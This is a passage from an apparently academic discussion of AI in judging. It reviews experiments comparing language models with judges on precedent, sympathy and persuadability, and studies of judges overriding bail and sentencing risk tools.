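Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received an earlier ruling that specific direction is unnecessary, which supported upholding the conviction. The other half received a ruling that required it, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His behaviour after the war has no obvious bearing on what the prosecution must prove.

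GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, while only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Across all four versions, GPT-4o responded to the precedent and not to the defendant's character. The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no significant effect on them.

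None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three of the 31 gave reasons that supported upholding the conviction and then voted to reverse it. GPT-4o never did this, but the judges had only an hour for the whole case. Spamann and Klöhn separately tested 91 law students, who decided much as GPT-4o did.

Instructions did little to make GPT-4o decide like the judges. When Posner and Saran told it that real judges consider sympathy, its response mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed this as irrelevant. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges respond to morality and policy as well as formal law. It upheld the conviction again and used policy arguments to defend the precedent.

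The researchers then repeated the test in 14 other set-ups, most of them with newer models. In 12 of these, the models' decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro, which read the full documents, followed precedent and showed no effect of sympathy. Llama 4 Scout also read them in full, but sympathy did affect its decisions. The lack of a sympathy effect in GPT-4o may therefore be partly due to its summaries, which could have dropped the details that made the defendant likeable.

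### A cap on damages

The second test in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a dispute more typical of an American judge's work than a war-crimes appeal. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given this dispute to 61 federal judges. A woman is badly injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, both friends lived in the other, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

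Some judges sat in Wyoming, which has a clear rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann treated as the state where both friends lived. The case materials also made either the injured woman or the driver more likeable.

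GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times, and in all 200 runs it reached the result that the experiment counted as correct. The judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the more likeable party.

The percentages that Posner and Saran report for each version imply these counts for the judges:

| Law the judge had to apply | Result counted as correct | Judges | Reached that result |
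|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming rule | Cap | 5 | 3 |
| Wyoming rule | No cap | 8 | 7 |
| South Dakota standard | Cap | 23 | 6 |
| South Dakota standard | No cap | 25 | 16 |

The 52 per cent figure therefore mainly reflects the South Dakota standard, which 48 of the 61 judges had to apply. Ten of the 13 judges given the Wyoming rule followed it.

Posner and Saran doubt that the standard had only one correct answer. The standard tells a judge to consider where the injury and the driving happened and where the parties lived, and an official comment says only that the shared home state is "likely" to have the strongest connection. One judge chose Kansas partly because the friends had rented the car there and the woman was treated there, which is a respectable argument. GPT-5's perfect score under the standard may mean that it chose the same one of two defensible readings every time.

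Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, GPT-4o scored 90 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored only 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 followed the South Dakota standard every time but never followed the Wyoming rule, an error that a judge who saw only its South Dakota rulings would have missed. It apparently applied the law of the friends' home state whatever the court's own rule was.

### Mistake or justice

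One reading of both experiments is that the judges got the law wrong. They were in a hurry, some confused the two states, and some let a defendant's remorse influence an unrelated question. The other reading is that they understood what the law required and chose not to follow it. On this view, such departures are part of a judge's job, and a system that never departs from the rule does not do the whole job.

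Posner and Saran lean towards the second reading of the war-crimes results because GPT-4o's decisions were like the students'. They argue that if GPT-4o were a better judge than the professionals, the students would be too. That inference is weak, because students could follow precedent more faithfully than judges do and still be much worse at running a trial or deciding whom to believe. The students' reasoning also differed from GPT-4o's, which never included policy, whereas 63 per cent of students discussed policy in their reasons, compared with 16 per cent of the judges.

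Testing what makes the departures disappear would provide better evidence. If researchers told the judges which state the friends had lived in and let them reconsider, the judges would probably correct most simple mistakes but keep their deliberate departures. Another group of judges could decide the same choice-of-law question with no money at stake. If they followed the law, the cap would be the likely cause of the departures. Researchers could also show the judges the overall pattern and ask whether they would defend it in a published ruling.

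The direction of the departures provides some of this evidence. When the expected answer was to apply the cap, 19 of 28 judges avoided it. But 10 of the 33 judges for whom the expected answer was full damages applied the cap anyway, and they cannot have been trying to secure full compensation for the victim. If judges depart from the expected answer about 30 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to the cap, 8 or 9 of the 19 would have avoided it even if they had no objection to it. Dislike of the cap would then explain about 10 of the 29 departures, and the rest would be mistakes or different interpretations of an open standard. The groups were small, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that both explanations are partly true.

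The judges who avoided the cap have a fair defence, because the cap would have left a badly injured woman with a third of her damages, whether or not she was likeable. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, soon after these judges took part, because it infringed the right to a jury trial. Courts can evidently object to such caps openly and on legal grounds. But the judges in the experiment had to choose between two states' laws, not rule on whether one was valid, and most did not mention the effect of the cap. If full damages were awarded, the driver would also have had to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself.

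The war-crimes judges are harder to defend. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so they were free to reject it, but that does not explain why the defendant's remorse should matter. Posner and Saran suggest that remorse might be a sign of a less guilty state of mind during the war, but a court could not use it to decide whether the law requires specific direction.

### The letter of a rule and its purpose

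Language models are flexible about some kinds of rules. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models in experiments where a rule's wording conflicted with its purpose. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets disturbing customers. One customer brings a well-behaved guide dog, which breaks the wording of the rule without undermining its purpose. Another brings a squawking parrot, which the wording allows even though the noise is what the rule was meant to prevent. People and models rated how far they agreed that each customer had broken the rule.

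Wording and purpose both affected the ratings given by people and models. To check that the models were not repeating published answers, Nunes and colleagues wrote new scenarios that were not online when the four models in that test were trained. People and all four models put slightly less weight on the wording in the new scenarios. However, the volunteers were not judges, and saying that somebody broke a rule is different from saying what a court should do about it.

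*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three AI models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide on the basis of justice. Asking them for reasons or giving them precedents changed little. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

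The two findings may be consistent. A judge can exempt the guide dog by reading the restaurant's rule in light of its purpose, which is close to what Aristotle meant by equity. But the purpose of the damages cap is to limit what injured people receive, so a judge who avoids it for the victim's sake must set aside both the rule's wording and its purpose in favour of a value from outside the rule. Models seem much better at the first task than at the second, though the studies also used different models and questions.

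The recommendation can depend heavily on which model a court uses. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and the other party could receive full compensation. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 per cent of the time. Lawyers have disagreed for generations about whether a contract is a promise to keep or a choice between performing and paying, and a court that buys one of these systems may be taking a side without knowing it.

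Newer models will not necessarily be more formalistic. Posner and Saran think the trend is towards formalism, because the two strongest models they tested in the damages case always gave the expected answer. But Nunes and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to purpose when it used more computation for reasoning, though most of the reasoning models they tested hardly changed.

### How advocates sway AI judges

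A model can be open to influence even if a defendant's likeability does not affect it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied what happens when two sides argue before an AI judge. They presented early results at a conference in June 2026. The 15 disputes they used came from appeals in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent people had already disagreed about the answer.

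Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, with every advocate arguing both sides of every dispute. Then 20 AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, decided contests between randomly chosen arguments. Because each advocate appeared on either side at random, the merits should cancel out, and an AI judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would let each advocate win half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured how far the results departed from that:

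persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of contests the two advocates won, and n is the total number of contests. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the score is 50/200, or 0.25, which is also the distance between 75 and 50 per cent.

All 20 AI judges were persuadable to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58 and 71 per cent of contests, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the stronger won between 63 and more than 90 per cent. Sympathy had not swayed Gemini 3 Pro in either of Posner and Saran's tests, but in its most lopsided pairing it favoured the stronger advocate in between 66 and 73 per cent of contests.

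A score of zero would not be ideal either, because there is no point in hearing the parties if nothing they say can matter. Part of the advantage probably came from better legal points, since weaker advocates did slightly better after seeing the arguments from the real case. A judge can also score low because it cannot tell good arguments from bad. GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting seemed hard to persuade, but when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, which is legally irrelevant, it changed its decision 58 per cent of the time. The most stable judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still did so in 11 per cent of contests.

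Human judges also respond to good advocates, and these contests had no human judges for comparison. Emotion can sometimes affect a model's decisions. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested AI jurors in controversial criminal cases and found that their first impressions were hard to change and that an emotional statement from the defendant could help or backfire. A model playing a juror may behave differently from one playing a judge.

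### Codified justice, equity and mercy

The experiments show how AI could shift people's preference from equitable to codified justice, as Re and Solow-Niederman predicted. Once researchers can score each ruling as right or wrong, they count a judge's hesitation over the cap as an error. Re and Solow-Niederman also feared that a legal system run this way would become harder to understand and would alienate people.

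Codified justice could benefit the unsympathetic defendant in the war-crimes case. His sneering made the judges more likely to uphold his conviction, although he was entitled to the same law as the remorseful defendant. Katz and Zamir also found much less random variation in the models' decisions than in people's.

Consistency can be mistaken for accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average sentence that judges gave, because nobody knows the correct one. All the models were closer to the average than the judges were, and the study suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately. But suppose five judges give one, two, three, four and five years. Their average is three years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 1.2 years. A machine that always gives three and a half years differs by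 only half a year. If the judge who gave two years was the only one who noticed something that mattered, the machine's closeness to the average is no advantage.

The philosopher John Tasioulas separates equity from mercy. Equity gives people what justice requires when a general rule fails to do so. Mercy is a charitable reason for punishing somebody less than he deserves, for instance because he has sincerely repented. In the war-crimes case, the defendant's remorse could therefore be a good reason for a shorter sentence but not for an acquittal. A judge moved by that remorse should consider it at sentencing, and should not reject a machine's recommendation on guilt for leaving it out.

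In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), Tasioulas argued that the debate about AI judges focuses too much on whether their decisions match the law. He thought the process matters too, including whether somebody can explain the decision and answer for it, and whether there is reciprocity between judge and judged. He did not rule out machines replacing judges in some settings.

### When the judge is unsure what is right

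Judges are sometimes uncertain about values as well as facts. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls uncertainty about what one ought to do "normative uncertainty" and uses it to argue against both sides of the debate. With better sensors, a self-driving car might predict exactly whom it will hit if it turns, but its designers could not decide from that alone whether it should turn.

Suppose a landlord is entitled to evict a family today, but the tenant gave birth last week. The judge is 60 per cent confident that the court should enforce the eviction date strictly and 40 per cent confident that doing so would be a grave injustice. If strict enforcement is right, delaying the eviction by a month is a small wrong, say 1. If strict enforcement is unjust, evicting the family today is a large wrong, say 10. The expected wrong is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for eviction today and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the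 delay. The delay is therefore the safer choice, even though the judge thinks strict enforcement is probably right.

A machine built to follow the more likely view would evict the family. Cox objects that building in one view ignores the stakes. It can also miss an option that is better on one view and no worse on the other. If evicting the family on Friday is just as good as on Monday under the strict view, and better under the other view, the judge should choose Friday, but a machine with only the strict view has no reason to. The main difficulty with such sums is that they require putting the wrongs recognised by two moral views on one scale, and philosophers disagree about how to do that, or whether anyone can.

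Cox's argument also weakens the common claim that human judges are preferable because they can explain their decisions and machines cannot. The judge in the eviction case would probably write that fairness requires a delay. But the real reason was a hedge between two views, and under one of them fairness does not require a delay. Even an honest, careful judge may therefore give reasons that do not match how they decided.

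Her objection to machines applies most clearly to systems with one fixed objective. A language model can set out several moral views and what is at stake under each, so a judge could ask for that before asking for a result. But when the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments decided alone, they behaved much as Cox fears, and either law or justice completely overrode the other, depending on the instruction.

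### A human decision or a better one

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions made solely by automated means. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq asked what could justify a general right of this kind. He considered four grounds: overall accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, and harm to society at large. He found that none of them supports a general right to a human decision, and proposed instead a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision", with protections for due process, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese later called this a right to a better decision.

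Huq's proposal applies to hard cases less often than the slogan suggests. He was writing about decisions that officials make in large numbers and with enough past data to make useful predictions, such as welfare claims and the predictions behind bail and sentencing. He excluded many of the matters that courts resolve at trial. Even at a bail hearing, a well-calibrated forecast doesn't settle how much risk justifies detention, which is a policy choice.

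Arguments for having a human judge decide hard cases can rest on accuracy, authority or accountability, and some of these weaken more than others as models improve.

The claim about accuracy is the most open to challenge. Paar (2026) argues that AI falls short in all the core abilities of judging, from finding facts to giving reasoned justifications. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports a similar view from focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them Supreme Court justices. One said that a judge's job includes noticing when logic leads to a result that looks wrong, and the participants felt that AI could not do this. The guide-dog experiments suggest that models can already do a simple version of it. Where Hart is right that the law leaves a choice, there is no correct answer, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the judge or the machine.

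Authority concerns who may choose between competing values for everybody else. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether AI's output should count as law even if it copies human legal reasoning perfectly. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's ruling would come from correlations among features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. Somebody who wins a routine debt claim may not care where the correct result came from. But a ruling in a hard case binds later litigants, so they have reason to ask who chose the principle and on what grounds.

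Better models do not weaken this argument, but it could weaken if a legislature gave a machine power over small disputes and people came to accept its rulings. One of the British judges thought it might be a matter of principle that a human should decide whether to take children from their families, even if AI did it better. The groups recognised that attitudes could shift after 15 years of AI decisions elsewhere in life.

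Accountability means that an identifiable person answers for the decision, by giving reasons in public and by facing appeal or, in serious cases, discipline. It is a strong argument in principle, but in practice it depends on judges disclosing why they decided as they did, and none of the war-crimes judges mentioned the sympathy that seems to have influenced them. It also depends on the judge making the decision, since a judge who signs a draft without reading it is accountable only in name.

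Authority and accountability are therefore better reasons than accuracy for leaving hard cases to human judges. But they only determine who should decide, and a judge with the right to reject a recommendation can still do so for a bad reason.

### Signs of a hard case

The most reliable sign that a case turns on competing values is that competent lawyers disagree about it after accepting the same facts. Conflicting lines of precedent or a split appeal on the same point are good evidence of this. Disagreement between opposing counsel is not, because they are paid to argue opposite sides. The judge can check by trying to write a short, honest paragraph justifying each result. If the judge cannot write one of them without leaving out an inconvenient statute, the case is probably easy.

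The wording of the law is another guide. Phrases such as "most significant relationship", "reasonable" or "the best interests of the child" require the judge to evaluate the circumstances, so a recommendation that treats them as a formula is incomplete. With a more precise rule, the judge should ask what it is for and whether applying it here would serve that purpose. Punishing someone for an emergency trip to hospital would not serve the purpose of a curfew. Applying the damages cap does serve its purpose, so a judge who wants to avoid it needs a legal ground, such as a constitutional challenge, and not just a sense that the rule is harsh.

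A language model can help reveal a hard case if its answers are unstable. To check, the judge or a clerk can reverse the order of the parties' arguments or ask a second model. If the result changes, the recommendation deserves little weight on the question of value. A stable result is much less informative. For example, GPT-5 applied the law of the friends' home state in all 100 of its South Dakota runs, even though the standard arguably allowed either state's law. Given Katz and Zamir's results, a judge should also assume that a model told to apply the law has not considered whether the outcome is just.

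### Signs of mere sympathy

In their experiments, Spamann and his co-authors changed who the parties were but kept the legal question the same. A judge can use the same test by asking, for example, whether the cap would still seem unjust if the injured woman were a drug dealer and the driver a paramedic. If the objection disappears, it was about the person rather than the rule.

It is a bad sign if a judge is unwilling to write down the reason for an override. A court can easily write an exception for medical emergencies into a ruling, and other defendants could rely on it, but it could not give "he seemed sorry" as a reason when deciding whether the legal elements of a war crime were met. The judge should also check whether the law considers the fact at a different stage, as it often does with remorse, or makes personal circumstances part of the question, as in custody decisions. In either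 case, the judge can consider the fact openly.

Judges can easily overlook people outside the courtroom. In an eviction case, the judge may see the tenant with a newborn but not the family waiting to move into the flat. Delaying the eviction may still be right, but a judge who has not considered the second family is probably responding to whoever is present.

Feeling sorry for somebody is still a good reason to look again at a recommendation, because discomfort is often the first sign a judge has that a rule has given the wrong result. The midnight driver may be polite and frightened, and the judge may want to let him off before working out why. But the exception should also hold if he is rude and has three earlier convictions.

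## Judging whether an override would improve on the recommendation

A judge who finds a fact or value that the tool did not account for has a reason to doubt the recommendation. Doubt alone does not justify an override, because the opposite decision may be even more likely to be wrong.

Suppose a judge sets aside 100 cases that look exceptional, and the tool is wrong in 30 of them, compared with 15 in 100 ordinary cases. She is right to trust it less in these cases, but if she overrides it in all 100, she corrects the 30 wrong decisions and makes the other 70 wrong. She would do better to override only where her doubt is strongest. If she overrides 20 of the cases and the tool was wrong in 14 of them, she corrects 14 decisions and spoils 6, so the errors fall from 30 to 22.

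### The break-even rule

If both kinds of error are equally bad, a judge should override a yes-or-no recommendation only when it is more likely to be wrong than right, given everything the judge knows.

The errors are often not equally bad. Let F be the loss from following a wrong recommendation and O the loss from overriding a right one. Following the recommendation has an expected loss of q × F, and overriding it has an expected loss of (1 − q) × O. Overriding is better when:

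q > O / (F + O)

At a bail hearing, the threshold depends on the direction of the override. As in the earlier calculation of the cut-off for detention, a needless detention counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case of misconduct as a loss of k. The judge should then override a recommendation to release when q is above 1/(1 + k), and a recommendation to detain when q is above k/(1 + k). With k = 3, the thresholds are 25 and 75 per cent, so the judge needs much stronger grounds to release against advice than to detain against it.

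The rule also indicates how strong a new fact has to be to justify an override. Take a defendant with a 15 per cent risk of misconduct, for whom the tool recommends release. To raise that risk to 50 per cent, the new fact must be about 5.7 times as common among people who commit misconduct as among similar people who don't. With k = 3, the risk only has to reach 25 per cent, and a fact 1.9 times as common is enough. Meehl's broken leg would pass either test, but few things a judge notices in a five-minute hearing are that informative.

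The weak point is q, the judge's own estimate. A judge who feels 60 per cent sure that a recommendation is wrong may be right in only 40 per cent of such cases. Checking this requires comparing many past overrides with their outcomes, only some of which courts see.

### The outcomes nobody sees

When a judge overrides the tool to release somebody, the court learns whether that person comes back, but nobody learns what a person detained against the tool's recommendation would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decisions select which outcomes, or labels, enter the data.

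The simplest way to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Suppose 100 defendants share a score, the judge releases 80, and 8 of those (10 per cent) commit misconduct. The method then estimates that 2 of the 20 detained defendants would have done so too. That is about right if the judge chose the 20 for reasons unrelated to their risk of misconduct. But if she chose them because they had told friends they were leaving the country, the true number might be 15, and the method would count 13 sound detentions as needless. It assumes that the judge has no useful private information, but whether she does is the main thing a study of overrides needs to find out.

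Random assignment of cases to judges offers a better way to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. In many courts the judge on shift takes whatever cases come in, so strict and lenient judges see much the same mix of defendants. Suppose the lenient judges release 90 per cent of defendants, of whom 12 per cent commit misconduct, and the strict judges release 80 per cent, of whom 10 per cent do. Extending a straight line through those two points gives an estimate of 14 per cent if everyone were released. Out of every 100 defendants, the strict judges release 80, of whom 8 commit misconduct, so their 20 detentions prevent about 6 cases and jail about 14 people who would not have committed misconduct.

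Nobody can say which 14, but the total is enough to compare judges with a tool. The method is weakest where the line extends beyond the most lenient judge, so it works best in courts where some judges release nearly everyone.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the most thorough study of judicial overrides, uses this method. It examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The city's points-based tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. It recommended detention only when the score for new arrests was 6, which happened in about 16 per cent of cases.

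Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall. The tool still influenced their decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

A raw comparison of misconduct rates would confuse skill with leniency. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85 per cent with the lowest scores. The measure for each judge is:

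Δ = M(judge) − M(tool at the same release rate)

Here M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A judge who is more lenient than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means the judge chose the wrong people to release.

The average Δ was 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the average misconduct rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 per cent did better. The 90 per cent figure is unchanged in the final version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

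Releasing defendants at random would give the average misconduct rate of all defendants, about 14.7 per cent, however many the court released. An estimated 69 per cent of judges had a higher rate. This estimate is much less certain than the 90 per cent figure. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all judges.

The main result changed little when Angelova and colleagues changed the definition of misconduct. Counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests produced similar results, and when they weighted each type by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. The result was also not mostly due to luck, since judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical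 noise. Still, most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably whether that judge beat the tool.

Other judges should be cautious about applying the 90 per cent to themselves, because the judges in this court had little chance to learn why a defendant had missed court. That is where a judge should have the greatest advantage over a formula. The judges generally made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report. The defendant then appeared by video link from the jail, the judge typically asked no questions, and the hearing lasted less than five minutes. The report did give the judges some information that the tool did not use, such as homelessness and a description of the alleged crime.

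### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group, generously counting judges as stronger if their estimated probability of being worse than the tool was below 90 per cent. Even so, misconduct in the stronger group was on average 1.5 points lower than under the tool, while in the weaker group it was 3.5 points higher.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores, and they gave similar weight to the recorded facts. They seem to have differed in how they used everything else. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the recorded facts alone, and estimated the misconduct those predicted decisions would have led to. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, so whatever made them depart from their usual pattern was useful on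 average. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs and would have improved by keeping to their usual pattern.

The written reports give some idea of what went wrong. The weaker judges were less likely than the stronger ones to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult and people whose report listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, though both facts did predict misconduct.

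The weaker judges also reacted more to other people's cases. Angelova and colleagues studied judges after they heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The arrest provided almost no information about the defendants who came next, and the judge who heard the case was usually not the one who had released that defendant.

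The groups also chose different conditions of release. At the same risk score, the weaker judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to demand money bail. The stronger judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to demographic facts, especially race.

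Angelova and colleagues interpret all this as a difference in skill at prediction, but some of it may be a difference in skill at supervision. If treatment or regular check-ins reduce misconduct, defendants whose judge orders them will commit less of it, even if that judge is no better at predicting who is dangerous. The distinction hardly matters to the defendant, but it matters to a judge who wants to learn from the stronger group, because ordering treatment is easier to copy than good intuition.

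Experience did not predict which group a judge belonged to, nor did sex, race, political affiliation or a law degree. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, the only statistically significant link to a judge's background. A judge therefore can't infer from a long career that their overrides are good.

### Harsh and lenient overrides

The study does not quite show that nine in ten judges should simply follow the tool, because a comparison at a fixed release rate measures a whole set of decisions together. If a judge releases someone with a high score and the release rate has to stay the same, the judge must jail someone with a lower score instead. The loss could come mainly from the lenient override, mainly from the harsh one, or from both.

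The averages that Angelova and colleagues report imply that, in every 1,000 cases, judges released roughly 86 people whom the tool would have detained. About 29 per cent of those people committed misconduct, so the recommendation to detain was wrong for the other 71 per cent. By the break-even rule, these lenient overrides were worthwhile as a group if a missed case of misconduct is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless detention (k below about 2.4).

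The harsh overrides look much worse. In the same 1,000 cases, judges detained about 100 people whom the tool would have released. The estimates imply that only about 10 per cent of them would have committed misconduct, a slightly lower share than among the low-scoring people the judges released. Those detentions make sense only if k is above about 9. The 10 per cent figure is very rough, and the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 23 per cent, but even at 23 per cent k would have to be above 3.

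*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, which suggests that lenient overrides do limited harm.

So a bail judge in a court like this one should be more suspicious of the urge to jail somebody against the tool's advice than of the urge to release somebody against it. This is the reverse of what the thresholds for k = 3 might suggest, since they require less evidence for a harsh override than for a lenient one. But these judges seem to have lacked even that lesser amount of evidence for their harsh overrides.

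### Judges without a tool in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared New York City judges' bail decisions with those the researchers' algorithm would have made. The judges had never seen the algorithm, so there were no overrides to examine.

The paper's method for dealing with selective labels avoids some of the guesswork. Suppose lenient judges release 90 defendants in 100 and strict judges release 80, from the same mix of cases. The researchers can let the algorithm choose 10 of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. The outcomes for the remaining 80 are on record because the lenient judges released them. If those 80 committed less misconduct than the 80 whom the strict judges released, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges did.

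According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the algorithm could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more misconduct. In either case, it could also have reduced racial disparities. The larger simulations had to include people whom lenient judges did not release, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about them.

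The judges were too ready to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The additional defendants whom strict judges jailed came from across the whole range of risk, rather than being the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. A model that imitated the judges outperformed them, whereas in the mid-Atlantic study such a model outperformed only the weaker group of judges.

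Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with a stricter test for mistakes. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may accept more risk for that kind of defendant. Rambachan allowed for a wide range of such preferences and counted as mistakes only the decisions that those preferences could not explain. By this test, at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct.

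Rambachan's figure is consistent with the 90 per cent from the other city because it is a minimum and counts only judges whose choices no plausible preference could justify, while Angelova and colleagues count any judge who does worse than the tool on average. Rambachan also found that an algorithm clearly improved results when it replaced judges only in the kinds of case where they made systematic mistakes. When it replaced them in all cases, whether results improved depended on how one valued the different errors.

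### Virginia's sentencing recommendations

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, 2024) found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations and that the tool's influence declined over time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, an offender's age, employment and marital status predicted lenient departures, while race predicted harsh ones, with longer sentences for Black offenders.

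Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations to keep people out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges based their decisions on information the tool lacked.

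The judges' departures are also harder to call mistakes. Sentencing has aims that a forecast of reoffending leaves out, and a judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence may know that young people reoffend more. But no legitimate aim of sentencing calls for a longer sentence because the offender is Black, so unless some unrecorded fact explains the racial pattern, the overrides that produced it made things worse.

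### The randomised trial in Wisconsin

All these studies rely on records of ordinary court business. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk tool with real bail decisions, which ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, a recommendation and the supporting facts only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a written promise to return.

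In the 1,891 cases analysed so far, the printout made almost no difference. The judge accepted a signature bond in 705 of 948 cases with it and in 705 of 943 without it.

The judge could release the same number of people with the tool but make better choices about whom to release, so the analysis has to go beyond the total. It can do so because random assignment made the two groups alike. Suppose 75 of every 100 arrestees would stay out of trouble if released on a signature, and the judge releases 55 of those 75 without the tool and 57 with it. Needless cash bail then falls from 20 people to 18. A researcher who didn't know the figure of 75 could still find the difference of two by counting the people in each group who were released and stayed out of trouble.

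With this method, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the overall error rate did not change. They also found no good evidence that the judge overrode the tool in the right cases.

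Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined how the tool would have performed without a judge. No group of defendants received its decisions automatically, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. That range was still enough to show that following the PSA recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also too harsh when they tested it on the same recorded facts.

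Whether the tool was worse overall depends on how bad each kind of error is considered to be. The judge was clearly better if a needless demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed new arrest (k of 0.56 or less). At higher values of k, including when the two errors are equally bad or the missed arrest is worse, the data did not show which was better. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio from 1:100 to 100:1.

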